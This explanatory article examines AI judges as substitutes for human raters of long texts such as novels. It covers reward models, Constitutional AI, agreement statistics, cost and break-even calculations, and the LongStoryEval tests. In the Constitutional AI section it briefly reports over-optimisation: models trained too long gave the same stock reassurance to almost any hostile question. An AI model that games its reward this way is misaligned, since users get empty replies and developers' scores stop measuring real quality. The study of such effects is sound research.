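# AI feedback in place of human evaluation for long documents

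## Human ratings, AI ratings and how they are compared

In human evaluation, people read pieces of writing and rate each one or choose the best of several. Developers of language models rely on it because most writing has no answer key. A computer can run code or check a sum, but it can't look up whether one summary is better than another. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a sample answer, and they often miss whether the text is coherent, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field.

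In recent years developers have handed much of the work of evaluating text to language models. An AI judge is a language model asked to rate a text or to say which of several texts is better. A person can read a chatbot's reply in a minute but needs many hours to compare two novels, which a language model can get through in minutes. This speed is the basis for arguing that AI judges should replace human evaluators on long documents, or at least support them. The argument depends on AI judgements both costing less and being good enough for their intended use, and one can be true without the other. Checking whether they are good enough requires human judgements for comparison, and those have problems of their own.

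### Evaluation and training

Developers use judgements of text as evaluation signals, to decide which of two systems is better, and as training signals, to determine which outputs to reinforce. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about forty contractors for both in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For training, the contractors ranked OpenAI models' outputs for some 33,000 prompts. For evaluation, they compared outputs from the finished model, InstructGPT, with those from its predecessor, GPT-3, and preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time.

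Errors harm evaluation and training in different ways. An evaluation averages over hundreds of judgements, so noise, or random error, mostly cancels out, but bias doesn't because it leans the same way every time. A judge that favours long texts will favour the wordier system however many texts it reads. Training makes bias worse because it optimises for whatever the judge scores highly. If this goes too far, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

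### From a person's choice to a trained model

People's ratings are usually called human feedback when developers train a model on them. The model writes two responses to a prompt, such as a request for a story about a wise frog, and a person picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having each contractor rank four to nine outputs at once, since a ranking of four yields six comparisons and one of nine yields thirty-six.

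People cannot judge every output a model writes during training, so developers use human comparisons to train a reward model to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model gives each output a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them gives the probability that a person would prefer the first output. A difference of zero means a 50% chance, and a difference of one means a 73% chance. The InstructGPT reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72% of the time, and those of contractors whose comparisons were not in its training data 70% of the time.

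In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point, to limit over-optimisation.

AI feedback began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It replaces the person who chooses between answers with an AI judge, and the steps after that choice stay the same. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, kept 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were and used a language model to produce 182,831 comparisons of how harmless they were. The only human input on harmlessness was sixteen written principles and a few worked examples. For each comparison, the software picked one principle at random and put it to the judge as a question, such as "Which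 of these assistant responses is less harmful?" They trained the reward model on the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, which worked much better than using only the judge's choice.

Over-optimisation occurred here too. Models that Bai and colleagues trained for too long began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any hostile question. Some later systems skip the reward model and train on the AI judge's score. Experiments have since compared AI feedback with human feedback directly.

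### What an AI judge receives and returns

An AI judge needs the text, the criteria, and an instruction about the form of the verdict. Sometimes it also gets a reference answer. It returns the verdict and, on request, an explanation or suggestions for improvement. A prompt for comparing two novels, along the lines of the templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), might read:

> You are an experienced fiction editor. Below are two complete novels, A and B. Decide which is the better novel, considering plot, characters and prose. Explain your reasoning in one paragraph, then end with a single letter, A or B.
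>
> (full text of novel A)
>
> (full text of novel B)

A reward model can also score texts, but its criteria come from its training data and it usually offers no explanation. Editing the prompt is enough to change an AI judge's criteria. However, according to the background section of *JudgeStealer* (2026), the judge's verdict can also shift with the wording of the prompt, with the order of the texts, or by chance from one run to the next. Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of where it appears.

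Language models process text as tokens, and suppliers charge by the token. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The whole prompt has to fit inside the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

A judge can score one text alone, for instance from 1 to 10, decide which of two texts is better (a pairwise comparison), or rank a whole list. For novels of 120,000 tokens, the input is 120,000 tokens for a score, 240,000 for a pairwise comparison and 480,000 for a ranking of four. Scoring is therefore the easiest format to apply to books, but it is also the most likely to miss a small difference, because the judge never sees the texts side by side.

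Li and colleagues warn that scores and direct comparisons often disagree. A text that scores 5 can lose to one that scores 4 when the judge sees both. Pairwise verdicts can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A result from one format is thus weak evidence about another, even with the same judge and the same books.

### How a judge is itself judged

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a reference judgement, the human rating, ranking or label used as the standard. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match it. Random guessing would score 50% in a pairwise comparison, so researchers often report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha instead. Both rescale agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

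For rankings the common measure is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (the reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Suppose readers rank four novels A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the AI judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four novels make six pairs. The judge has five pairs in the readers' order and one, B and C, the wrong way round, so

tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, which here gives 83%. A tau of 0.2 means that the judge orders 60% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. With ties, statisticians use an adjusted tau and the conversion is only approximate. On short lists, a high tau can easily arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four novels, four have a tau of 0.67 or higher, so a judge that shuffled the books at random would do at least this well one time in six.

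*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, compares human and AI ratings in a typical way. Six people labelled 90 chatbot replies, two people to each reply, and an AI judge labelled the same replies. On the benchmark's rubric, the judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the people agreed with each other (88.9%).

Comparing AI ratings with human ratings is useful only if the human ratings are sound, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, doubt that many are. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries that researchers often use to validate AI judges. The original raters saw five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges rate one or two summaries at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of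 "fluency". A correlation between the AI and human scores may therefore have little to do with fluency as the human raters understood it.

### When the human raters disagree

Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their trained contractors picked the same output about 73% of the time. When two contractors agree, a judge can match both, but when they differ, it can match only one. The judge's average agreement with the two therefore cannot exceed about 86.5%.

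If we assume that a true answer exists and that raters make mistakes independently, we can estimate how often each rater is right from how often they agree. *TripScore* (2025), a project on automated travel planning, has a worked example with three possible labels. Let r be the chance that a rater gives the true label. Two raters agree when both are right or both make the same mistake, so their agreement rate is r² + (1 − r)²/2. The raters agreed 71.7% of the time, which gives an r of about 84%. A perfect judge would therefore match a single rater only about 84% of the time. The actual judge matched 60% of the time, which corresponds to being right about 69% of the time.

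The same reasoning explains why an AI judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other. Two people's scores differ because both make errors, while a person's scores differ from an accurate judge's mostly because of the person's errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated essays with known true scores and two very noisy raters. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.48, on a version of kappa that counts large misses more heavily. A scorer that knew every true score reached 0.80 against the raters' average. Agreement between humans is therefore a poor upper limit for a judge, and a judge that exceeds it may still have a lot of room to improve.

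An AI judge can also agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still judge poorly. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that when two people disagree about an item, a third label chosen at random cannot make the agreement worse. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, its agreement with the human majority (alpha 0.72) was slightly higher than the agreement among the humans (0.70). But on the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model contradicted them 11% of the time. The overall figure obscured these errors because it included the disputed items. Reporting results separately for items on which people agree makes such errors visible. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of items,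 and the AI judge again performed better where human agreement was higher.

In *ReFigBench* (2026), an AI judge compared attempts to rebuild scientific figures as slides. It matched individual people's choices 72% of the time, while two people matched each other 59% of the time. Such a lead over human raters needs a closer look. Here the 59% comes from only 154 pairs, and the judge matched people 47% of the time, no better than chance, when its scores for the two attempts were less than two points apart.

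Fiction is a hard case because readers may disagree out of taste as well as by mistake. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared short literary excerpts. On writing quality, the trained readers agreed moderately (kappa 0.41) and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). Agreement can be higher on narrower questions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies in which agreement on how suspenseful a story's sentences are was 0.52 to 0.57. When the AI in the first study worked from prompts alone, without special training on an author, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing and the general readers preferred the AI's. No judge can agree with both groups, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) objects that averaging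 such ratings treats a difference between audiences as measurement error.

Two papers propose yes-or-no tests of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human rater at a time and ask whether the AI matches the remaining raters at least as well as the missing person did, with some allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes if it does so for at least half of the raters. The test needs the same people to rate every item, which is difficult with long documents because one person can rate only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. They take three human ratings per item, replace one with the AI's, and check that disagreement within the panel grows by no more than a tenth.

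Across 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, the AI passed the test in 35%, or in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Many of the judges were small open models, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, and on four datasets no judge passed with the standard prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a random judge begins to pass when agreement falls below about 0.1. The general readers' agreement of 0.08 on literary quality is below both thresholds. Where the test does apply, about 100 items with three raters each are often enough, which for novels would mean about 300 complete readings.

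## The argument from reading time

### The fantasy author task

The argument for using AI to help judge long documents predates the models that could do it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) imagined training an AI system to write fantasy novels. Training it on human ratings would be slow and expensive, because a user would have to read all of each novel to rate it. They proposed giving the user a second AI system as an assistant, which would summarise the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. The user would then rate the novel with the help of these notes.

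Leike and colleagues called the general method recursive reward modelling. A developer first trains an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, which can later help them judge a third. At every step, the assisting agent's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. For example, most educated people could summarise how a character changes in a novel, which is simpler than writing the novel because the summary concerns one aspect of the book and takes far less text.

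The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to mathematical puzzles whose solutions can be very hard to find but quick to check, such as finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. The assumption fails for tasks with few possible outputs, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one. It usually holds for these tasks too if the user also wants an explanation.

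Leike and colleagues saw two ways the scheme could go wrong. If the assistants' notes leave out some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction, including a bad one. One assistant's mistakes might also cause larger mistakes in the next agent, and Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow or die out along the chain. They also expected the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each step, as the user came to trust the assistants with more of the details.

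OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which Leike co-wrote, describes the end point of that trend as assistants that people could trust with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", so that people only had to communicate their preferences. In the experiment, models wrote critiques of short summaries, and people who saw eight critiques of a summary found 50% more flaws than people who saw none. When the summaries contained a planted flaw, critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%. An unaided person needed only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, so the experiment could not show how much critiques would help someone evaluate a book.

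### Three versions of the argument

People who say that AI can take over the reading may mean quite different things. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) considers a related problem, deciding whether a document is relevant to a search query, and arranges the options on a scale from people doing all the judging to AI doing all of it. For long documents, three arrangements cover most proposals.

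- **The AI decides.** The AI judge reads both novels and its verdict stands. This works if the judge's errors are small enough for the purpose.
- **The AI summarises and a person decides.** The person reads only the AI's notes, as in the fantasy author task. This works if the notes keep everything that would have affected the person's verdict.
- **The AI decides and people check a sample.** The AI judge gives every verdict, and people read a few of the novels in full to see how often it was wrong. This works if the sample is large enough to reveal the judge's errors and if someone corrects for them.

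Faggioli and colleagues also describe an arrangement where the AI proposes a verdict with an explanation and a person accepts or rejects it. This saves effort when the document is a web page, because the person can check the verdict by glancing at the page. Someone judging a novel saves no time if they read the whole book first, and if they read only the explanation, they are basing their decision on the AI's notes.

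### What a comparison costs

A human comparison takes reading time plus decision time. If L is the length of each text in words, v the reading speed in words per hour, d the decision time in hours and w the hourly wage, the cost is

c = w × (2L/v + d)

When an evaluator compares two documents, only the reading time grows with their length. Two 300-word chatbot replies take a little over two minutes to read, and deciding between them may take as long. With two novels, reading takes up nearly all of the evaluation time.

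The popular estimate that adults read 300 words a minute is too high. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. The difference comes from the longer words in non-fiction. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute.

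At 260 words a minute, reading two 100,000-word novels takes 12.8 hours. Ten minutes for the decision brings the total to about 13 hours, or $260 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The reading would take 14 hours at the non-fiction speed, nearly 17 for slow readers and a little over 10 for fast ones. A professional editor would charge more, and a careful judge who takes notes would read more slowly.

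For an AI judge, the same 200,000 words are about 267,000 tokens at the usual rate. Anthropic's *Pricing* says that recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, or about 347,000. The current prices for reading both novels once are as follows.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Tokens for two novels | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 347,000 | $2.77 |
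| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 347,000 | $1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | 347,000 | $0.69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 267,000 | $2.13 |
| A person at $20 an hour | – | – | $256 |

The GPT-6.2 Astra price comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Five thousand tokens of reasoning and explanation from Fable 5.2 add 20 cents, so a comparison by one of the most expensive judges costs about $3. A human evaluator costs nearly ninety times as much. Anthropic halves the price for customers who can wait for their results.

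Some suppliers charge more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price of a whole request to that model doubles when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Two novels of 100,000 words each fall just below the limit, but two of 105,000 words would exceed it and cost $5.60 to read instead of $2.80.

These prices complicate the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. Leike and colleagues allowed "easier" to mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. The assumption holds in every sense for a human novelist, because a book takes months to write and a day to read. But Fable 5.2 charges $40 per million output tokens, so it can write 100,000 words for about $7, before any planning or revision, while paying a person to read them costs $128. Judging the novel may still take less insight than writing it, but it costs about eighteen times as much.

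Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI comparisons to train their model to be harmless. If each comparison had been between two novels, human readers would have taken 2.4 million hours and cost about $48 million, while an AI judge at $3 a comparison would have cost about $550,000.

The three arrangements differ in cost too. For 100 comparisons of two novels, assuming that a person who works from notes reads a 2,000-word summary of each book:

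| Arrangement | Cost of 100 comparisons | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $26,000 | differences between readers |
| The AI decides and people check one in ten | $2,900 | AI bias that a small sample misses |
| The AI summarises and a person decides | $1,150 | whatever the summaries omit or get wrong |
| The AI decides | $300 | AI bias |

### Ways for people to read less

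The cost gap is smaller when people reuse their reading. A person who reads ten novels can compare each with every other, which makes 45 comparisons. The reading takes 64 hours, and the decisions take another seven and a half at ten minutes each. The total is about $1,430, or $32 per comparison. An AI judge would need 45 separate comparisons at $3 each, or $135 in all. The human cost is then about eleven times the AI cost instead of nearly ninety.

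The 45 comparisons give less information than 45 independent ones would. Each novel appears in nine of them, so a reader who misunderstands one book can get up to nine comparisons wrong. The reader also has to remember the first novel after eight working days of reading.

People can also skip most of the text when the question allows it. Faggioli and colleagues describe a test collection for search engines whose assessors judged more than 86,000 documents in a little over 700 hours, or about half a minute each, at a cost of about $15,000. They could work this fast because a glance is often enough to tell whether a document is relevant to a query. The argument from reading time is therefore strongest when the judgment depends on the whole text, such as whether a novel's ending follows from its beginning.

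Once reading accounts for most of the cost, doubling a document's length doubles the cost of both human and AI evaluation, so the AI judge's relative advantage stays the same. The absolute difference in cost grows, and the next calculation shows why that matters.

### What cheapness buys

Suppose a developer has a budget B to estimate the win rate, which is how often one model's novels beat another's. Human readers are accurate on average but expensive. An AI judge costs less per comparison, so the same budget buys a larger sample, but its judgments are biased in one direction. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

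Let s² be the variance of a single comparison, which for an even contest is 0.25. A budget B buys B/c comparisons at cost c each, and averaging over them divides the variance by their number. If the human readers have no bias, the expected squared error of their estimate is

human error² = s²c_h / B

The AI judge's estimate has a second term, the square of its bias b, which stays the same however many comparisons the developer buys:

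AI error² = b² + s²c_a / B

The two are equal when

B = s²(c_h − c_a) / b²

With s² = 0.25, a human cost of $260, an AI cost of $3 and a bias of five percentage points (b = 0.05), the break-even budget is 0.25 × 257 / 0.0025, which is $25,700. That pays for about 99 human comparisons. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Budget | Human comparisons | Human error | AI comparisons | AI error |
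|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600 | 10 | 15.8 | 867 | 5.3 |
| $13,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 4,333 | 5.1 |
| $26,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 8,667 | 5.0 |
| $104,000 | 400 | 2.5 | 34,667 | 5.0 |

The AI estimate is better than the human one only below the break-even budget. The AI column hardly changes because nearly all of the AI estimate's error is bias.

Because an AI comparison costs so little next to a human one, the break-even point is roughly s²/b² human comparisons, whatever the length of the text. The cost of those comparisons rises with length. If each takes ten minutes of a person's time, as evaluating a short summary did in OpenAI's experiment, the break-even budget is about $330, which many projects can afford. For novels it is about $26,000, so the case for an AI judge on long documents is that few projects can pay for enough human comparisons to do better.

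The break-even budget depends heavily on the AI judge's bias. It rises to about $160,000 if the bias is two points instead of five, and falls to $6,400, or 25 human comparisons, if the bias is ten points. The judge's price matters much less, since replacing the $3 judge with a 70-cent one moves the break-even point by under 1%. A developer choosing between a cheap judge and a less biased one should therefore almost always pay for the less biased one.

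The cost of producing the novels doesn't affect the break-even budget either, because it adds the same amount to c_h and c_a, and the formula depends only on their difference. But it reduces the number of comparisons a given budget buys, especially for AI feedback, where writing two novels costs more than judging them.

### Finding out how biased the judge is

The calculation assumes that b is known, but a developer with a new judge does not know it. Suppose people and the AI judge compare the same pairs of novels and agree on 80% of them. To distinguish a five-point bias from no bias, the developer needs a standard error of about 2.5 points, which takes around 320 pairs. At $260 per pair, the check costs about $83,000, more than three times the break-even budget. The 320 human verdicts collected for the check would also estimate the win rate to within about three points without the AI judge.

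So checking an AI judge thoroughly is not worthwhile for a single study of novels, but it can be if the developer uses the same judge for many later studies and its bias stays the same. The bias may change if the new novels are in another genre or come from a model with a different style.

The size of the bias also depends on the true answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked this out for judges that label answers correct or incorrect, and the same formula fits comparisons. Let θ be the true win rate, q₁ the chance that the judge recognises a real win, and q₀ the chance that it recognises a real loss. The win rate the judge reports is, on average,

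p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If a judge is right 80% of the time whichever model is better, its errors favour neither model. It reports a 50% win rate when the true rate is 50%, but 62% when the true rate is 70%. Random mistakes on single verdicts therefore pull the reported rate towards 50% rather than cancelling out. This makes a real difference between two models look smaller than it is, though the judge still gets the winner right. In Lee and colleagues' own example, the judge accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, so it overrates any system whose true score is below 75% and underrates any system above that.

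If the developer knows q₀ and q₁, solving the formula for θ removes the bias. Estimating them takes human verdicts, which are the expensive part for novels. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, when the two models are evenly matched and AI verdicts are unlimited, the corrected estimate is more precise than a plain count of the same human verdicts only if the judge agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. That rate is hard to reach when the reference judgement is one person's opinion. If raters agree as often as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, even a judge that always gave the true answer would agree with a single rater only about 84% of the time.

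A weighted combination is safer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives the AI judge's verdicts a separate weight for each pair of models. In simulations, that weight approaches one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. With large samples, adding the AI verdicts does not increase the overall variance. For two evenly matched models and a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, the best weight cuts the variance to 64% of the human-only figure, so 100 human comparisons become as informative as 156. At 90% agreement, they become as informative as 278. This is the best statistical case for having people check a sample, because the AI verdicts make a small number of human readings more informative while those readings correct the judge's bias.

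### Are the human ratings unbiased?

The break-even formula treated people as unbiased, which favors them. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that used language models to imitate human raters of chatbot answers, people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the one containing lists 69% of the time. The AI raters had similar preferences, at 64% and 63%.

If people have a bias b_h of their own, the break-even budget becomes

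B = s²(c_h − c_a) / (b² − b_h²)

With an AI bias of five points and a human bias of three, the break-even budget rises from about $26,000 to about $40,000. If the human bias is as large as the AI's, the AI estimate is better at every budget. The AlpacaFarm figures suggest that this can happen with length, since human and AI raters lean the same way by about the same amount. Checking the AI against human verdicts would not reveal this shared bias, because it would look like agreement.

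Whether an AI judge's preference for long answers counts as bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. Favoring length is an error when judging which novel is better written, but it helps predict which novel readers will prefer if readers prefer long novels. Much of the disagreement about AI judges of fiction is about which of these the judge should measure.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind of question in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked what share of a group, such as women, would call an online comment toxic, and compared estimates from people and language models with the answers of at least 50 members of the group. One member's own opinion is by definition an unbiased estimate, because it is a draw from the population, but it is an imprecise estimate of the average. A single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of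 three to five such opinions. People who guessed what others would say did worse than the models and consistently underestimated how many would find a comment toxic.

Amin and colleagues' result is less favourable to AI than the hundred comparisons in the break-even example because it concerns single items. A model may rate one comment too high and the next too low, and these errors partly cancel over a large test but remain for any one comment. If the same held for books, an AI estimate of how readers would receive a particular novel would be worth three to five readers. A publisher choosing between two manuscripts could realistically pay about $1,300 for five readers to match that estimate. But the toxicity figures come from short comments, and judging a novel is a different task. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse for groups that are small or rarely represented in their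 training data, which would be a problem for fiction aimed at a narrow readership.

Paid raters can bias an evaluation if they differ from the intended audience. For example, contractors who will read novels for $20 an hour may differ from the people who buy them. The problem is worse for long documents because fewer people will agree to read for thirteen hours than for two minutes.

### Speed and consistency

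AI judges save time as well as money. Human readers tire, and a thousand comparisons between novels would take them 13,000 hours, about six and a half years of full-time work for one person. An AI judge can run the comparisons in parallel. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists limits on how much text customers can send to the company's most capable model. At the highest listed limit, 40 million tokens a minute, submitting the novels for a thousand comparisons would take about seven minutes. At one million tokens a minute, it would take four and a half hours. For a developer who wants to test a new version of a model every week, the time saved may matter more than the money.

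An AI judge also applies the same written criteria to every text. Its verdicts can vary from run to run, but they tend to vary less than people's. On the variance measure in *AlpacaFarm*, single AI judges scored under 0.2 and people 0.34. The drawback is that all of one model's verdicts reflect the same set of preferences, whereas unusual preferences tend to balance out across many human readers.

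Longer deliberation does not always help either. When Amin and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning mode, some estimates got worse. The models shifted from estimating what the group would say towards applying a general standard of toxicity.

### What repeated queries can and cannot fix

Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces noise. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed number of queries among texts. Their method has the judge score every text a few times, estimates how much each text's scores vary, then uses the remaining queries on the texts whose scores vary most. On collections of short texts, it needed about half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error.

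Repeated queries are especially cheap for long documents because suppliers let customers store a prompt and reuse it. With Fable 5.2, storing two novels costs $3.47, and each later reading costs about 7 cents, plus the cost of the answer. Ten queries about the same pair cost around $6, compared with $30 without storage.

The mathematics of Saha and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's errors average zero. If a judge adds half a point to every novel written in the present tense, a hundred repetitions will measure that half point precisely and leave it in place. Amin and colleagues' formula for the average of k estimates shows what remains:

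error² = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of one estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. If γ is 0.5, averaging ten estimates leaves 55% of the original variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. In their experiments, repeated answers from the same model brought only modest gains, mostly because the answers hardly varied.

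Using several different models as a jury helps if their errors differ. Faggioli and colleagues doubted they would, because many models learn from much the same web text, and suggested training judges on different material. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a training method that averages the judgments of a jury of AI models. It lists as a limitation that averaging reduces variance but leaves the biases all the judges share.

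Position bias is an exception, because the developer can cancel it by asking the model twice with the novels in opposite order. The model must then read the novels in full again, since a stored prompt can be reused only if the text comes in the same order.

Other biases need a change to the judge. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used an AI judge to assess suggestions for improving the design of websites and apps, and the judge's false positive rate was 0.43. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt asking the judge to be conservative, its agreement with the human majority rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. A newer model reached 0.59. Agreement among the human experts was 0.72.

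If a bias persists after such changes, a developer can still account for it statistically. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the AI's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough remedies such as rewording the prompt and asking again. The paper's method includes the AI judge's rates of false approval and false rejection in the estimate, and lets them differ between kinds of output. For a novel, the most direct way to measure those rates is to compare the AI's verdicts with those of people who have read it.

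## AI judges and readers' ratings of whole novels

The break-even budget depends on how biased an AI judge is, which only experiments can show. Novels are convenient for these experiments because thousands of people have already read and rated them. The first experiments, however, used much shorter texts.

### Early tests on short stories

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave language models the same instructions and questions as human raters. They collected 200 short stories that people had posted on a writing forum and had GPT-2, a 2019 model, write 200 more from the same prompts. Three English teachers and four language models rated every story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, enjoyability and relevance to the prompt.

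The teachers preferred the human stories on all four questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT also preferred the human stories, but the two weaker models showed no clear preference. For enjoyment, the teachers' average ratings were 3.78 for the human stories and 2.59 for GPT-2's. ChatGPT rated both groups lower (2.44 and 1.59), while text-davinci-003 rated both higher, with a much smaller gap (3.99 and 3.84).

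Agreement on single stories was much weaker. For the human-written stories, the tau between text-davinci-003 and the teachers' average was 0.19 for enjoyment, meaning the model ordered about 60% of pairs as the teachers did. It was 0.38 for relevance, which mostly requires checking whether the story uses the prompt. The tau for enjoyment was low partly because the teachers hardly agreed with each other on how enjoyable the stories were (alpha was 0.08 on the human stories and −0.21, worse than chance, on GPT-2's).

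*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a later survey, found the same pattern. AI ratings agreed well with human ones when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. They are therefore likely to be more useful to a developer comparing two models than to a publisher choosing between two manuscripts.

### A test on 600 novels

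*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) introduces LongStoryEval, the largest English-language test on books. It contains 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, with an average length of 121,000 tokens and a maximum of 397,000. The AI judges' ratings are compared with each book's average star rating on Goodreads, the largest book review site. All the judges in the main experiment were trained only on text written before 2024, so their training data could not have included reviews of these books.

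Yang and Jin set aside 150 novels for testing. For each one, the judge wrote a review and scored eight aspects, such as plot, characters, writing and emotional impact, and then gave an overall score. They averaged five runs and calculated tau between the overall scores and the Goodreads averages, which compares how the two rank each of the 11,175 possible pairs of books.

### Four ways to judge a book

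In one-pass judging, the model receives the whole novel in a single prompt and then judges it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, could take in at most 128,000 tokens, so Yang and Jin could try this only on the shorter books.

In chapter-by-chapter judging, the model reads and scores one chapter at a time, with the book's title, genres and premise and a plot summary of the earlier chapters as context. The book's score is the average over all chapters. The model reads every sentence of the novel, but no single prompt contains both the beginning and the end.

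A third method imitates a reader whose opinion changes while reading. After each chapter, the model receives the new chapter, the summary so far, and its current reviews and scores, then revises those reviews and scores. The reviews and scores after the last chapter are its final evaluation.

In summary-based judging, a model first reads the book chapter by chapter, updating a plot summary and character profiles, and selects some passages to show the writing style. The judge then reads only this condensed version.

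The methods differ a lot in cost when the judge runs five times. This comparison assumes a 120,000-token novel with thirty chapters, a 2,000-token running summary, 1,000 tokens for one set of reviews, and 4,000 tokens for the condensed version with excerpts. The dollar figures use GPT-6.1 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models* in November 2026.

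| Method, five verdicts on one novel | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 600,000 | 5,000 | $1.25 |
| Chapter-by-chapter | 1,080,000 | 210,000 | $4.26 |
| Revised after each chapter | 1,230,000 | 210,000 | $4.56 |
| Summary-based | 200,000 | 65,000 | $1.05 |

Summary-based judging is cheap because a model reads the full book only once. Yang and Jin paid $94 to run the summary-based method with GPT-4o, $416 for chapter-by-chapter judging and $499 for the revised verdict. The token counts they list beside these amounts are too low. They give 11.5 million for chapter-by-chapter judging, but five readings of 150 average-length novels would take about 91 million.

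Stored prompts now make one-pass judging the cheapest method. Sol costs 10 cents per million tokens for stored text, so five one-pass verdicts cost about 40 cents. The other methods can also reuse stored text, but about half or more of their cost is for text the model writes.

### How well the judges matched readers

Yang and Jin's tables print tau in hundredths, so an entry of 15.2 means 0.152.

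| Method | GPT-4o, tau | Pairs in readers' order | DeepSeek-V2.5, tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass (books that fit) | 0.055 | 53% | 0.048 |
| Chapter-by-chapter | 0.152 | 58% | 0.151 |
| Revised after each chapter | 0.109 | 55% | 0.116 |
| Summary-based | 0.134 | 57% | 0.144 |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. If a judge's scores were unrelated to readers' opinions, tau on 150 books would still fall within about 0.055 of zero two-thirds of the time, and it would vary more on the smaller set of books that fit in one pass. The one-pass result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The chapter-by-chapter tau is nearly three times 0.055, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is too close to the summary-based tau to show a difference between the two methods with only 150 books. Chapter-by-chapter judging costs four times as much and is at most slightly better.

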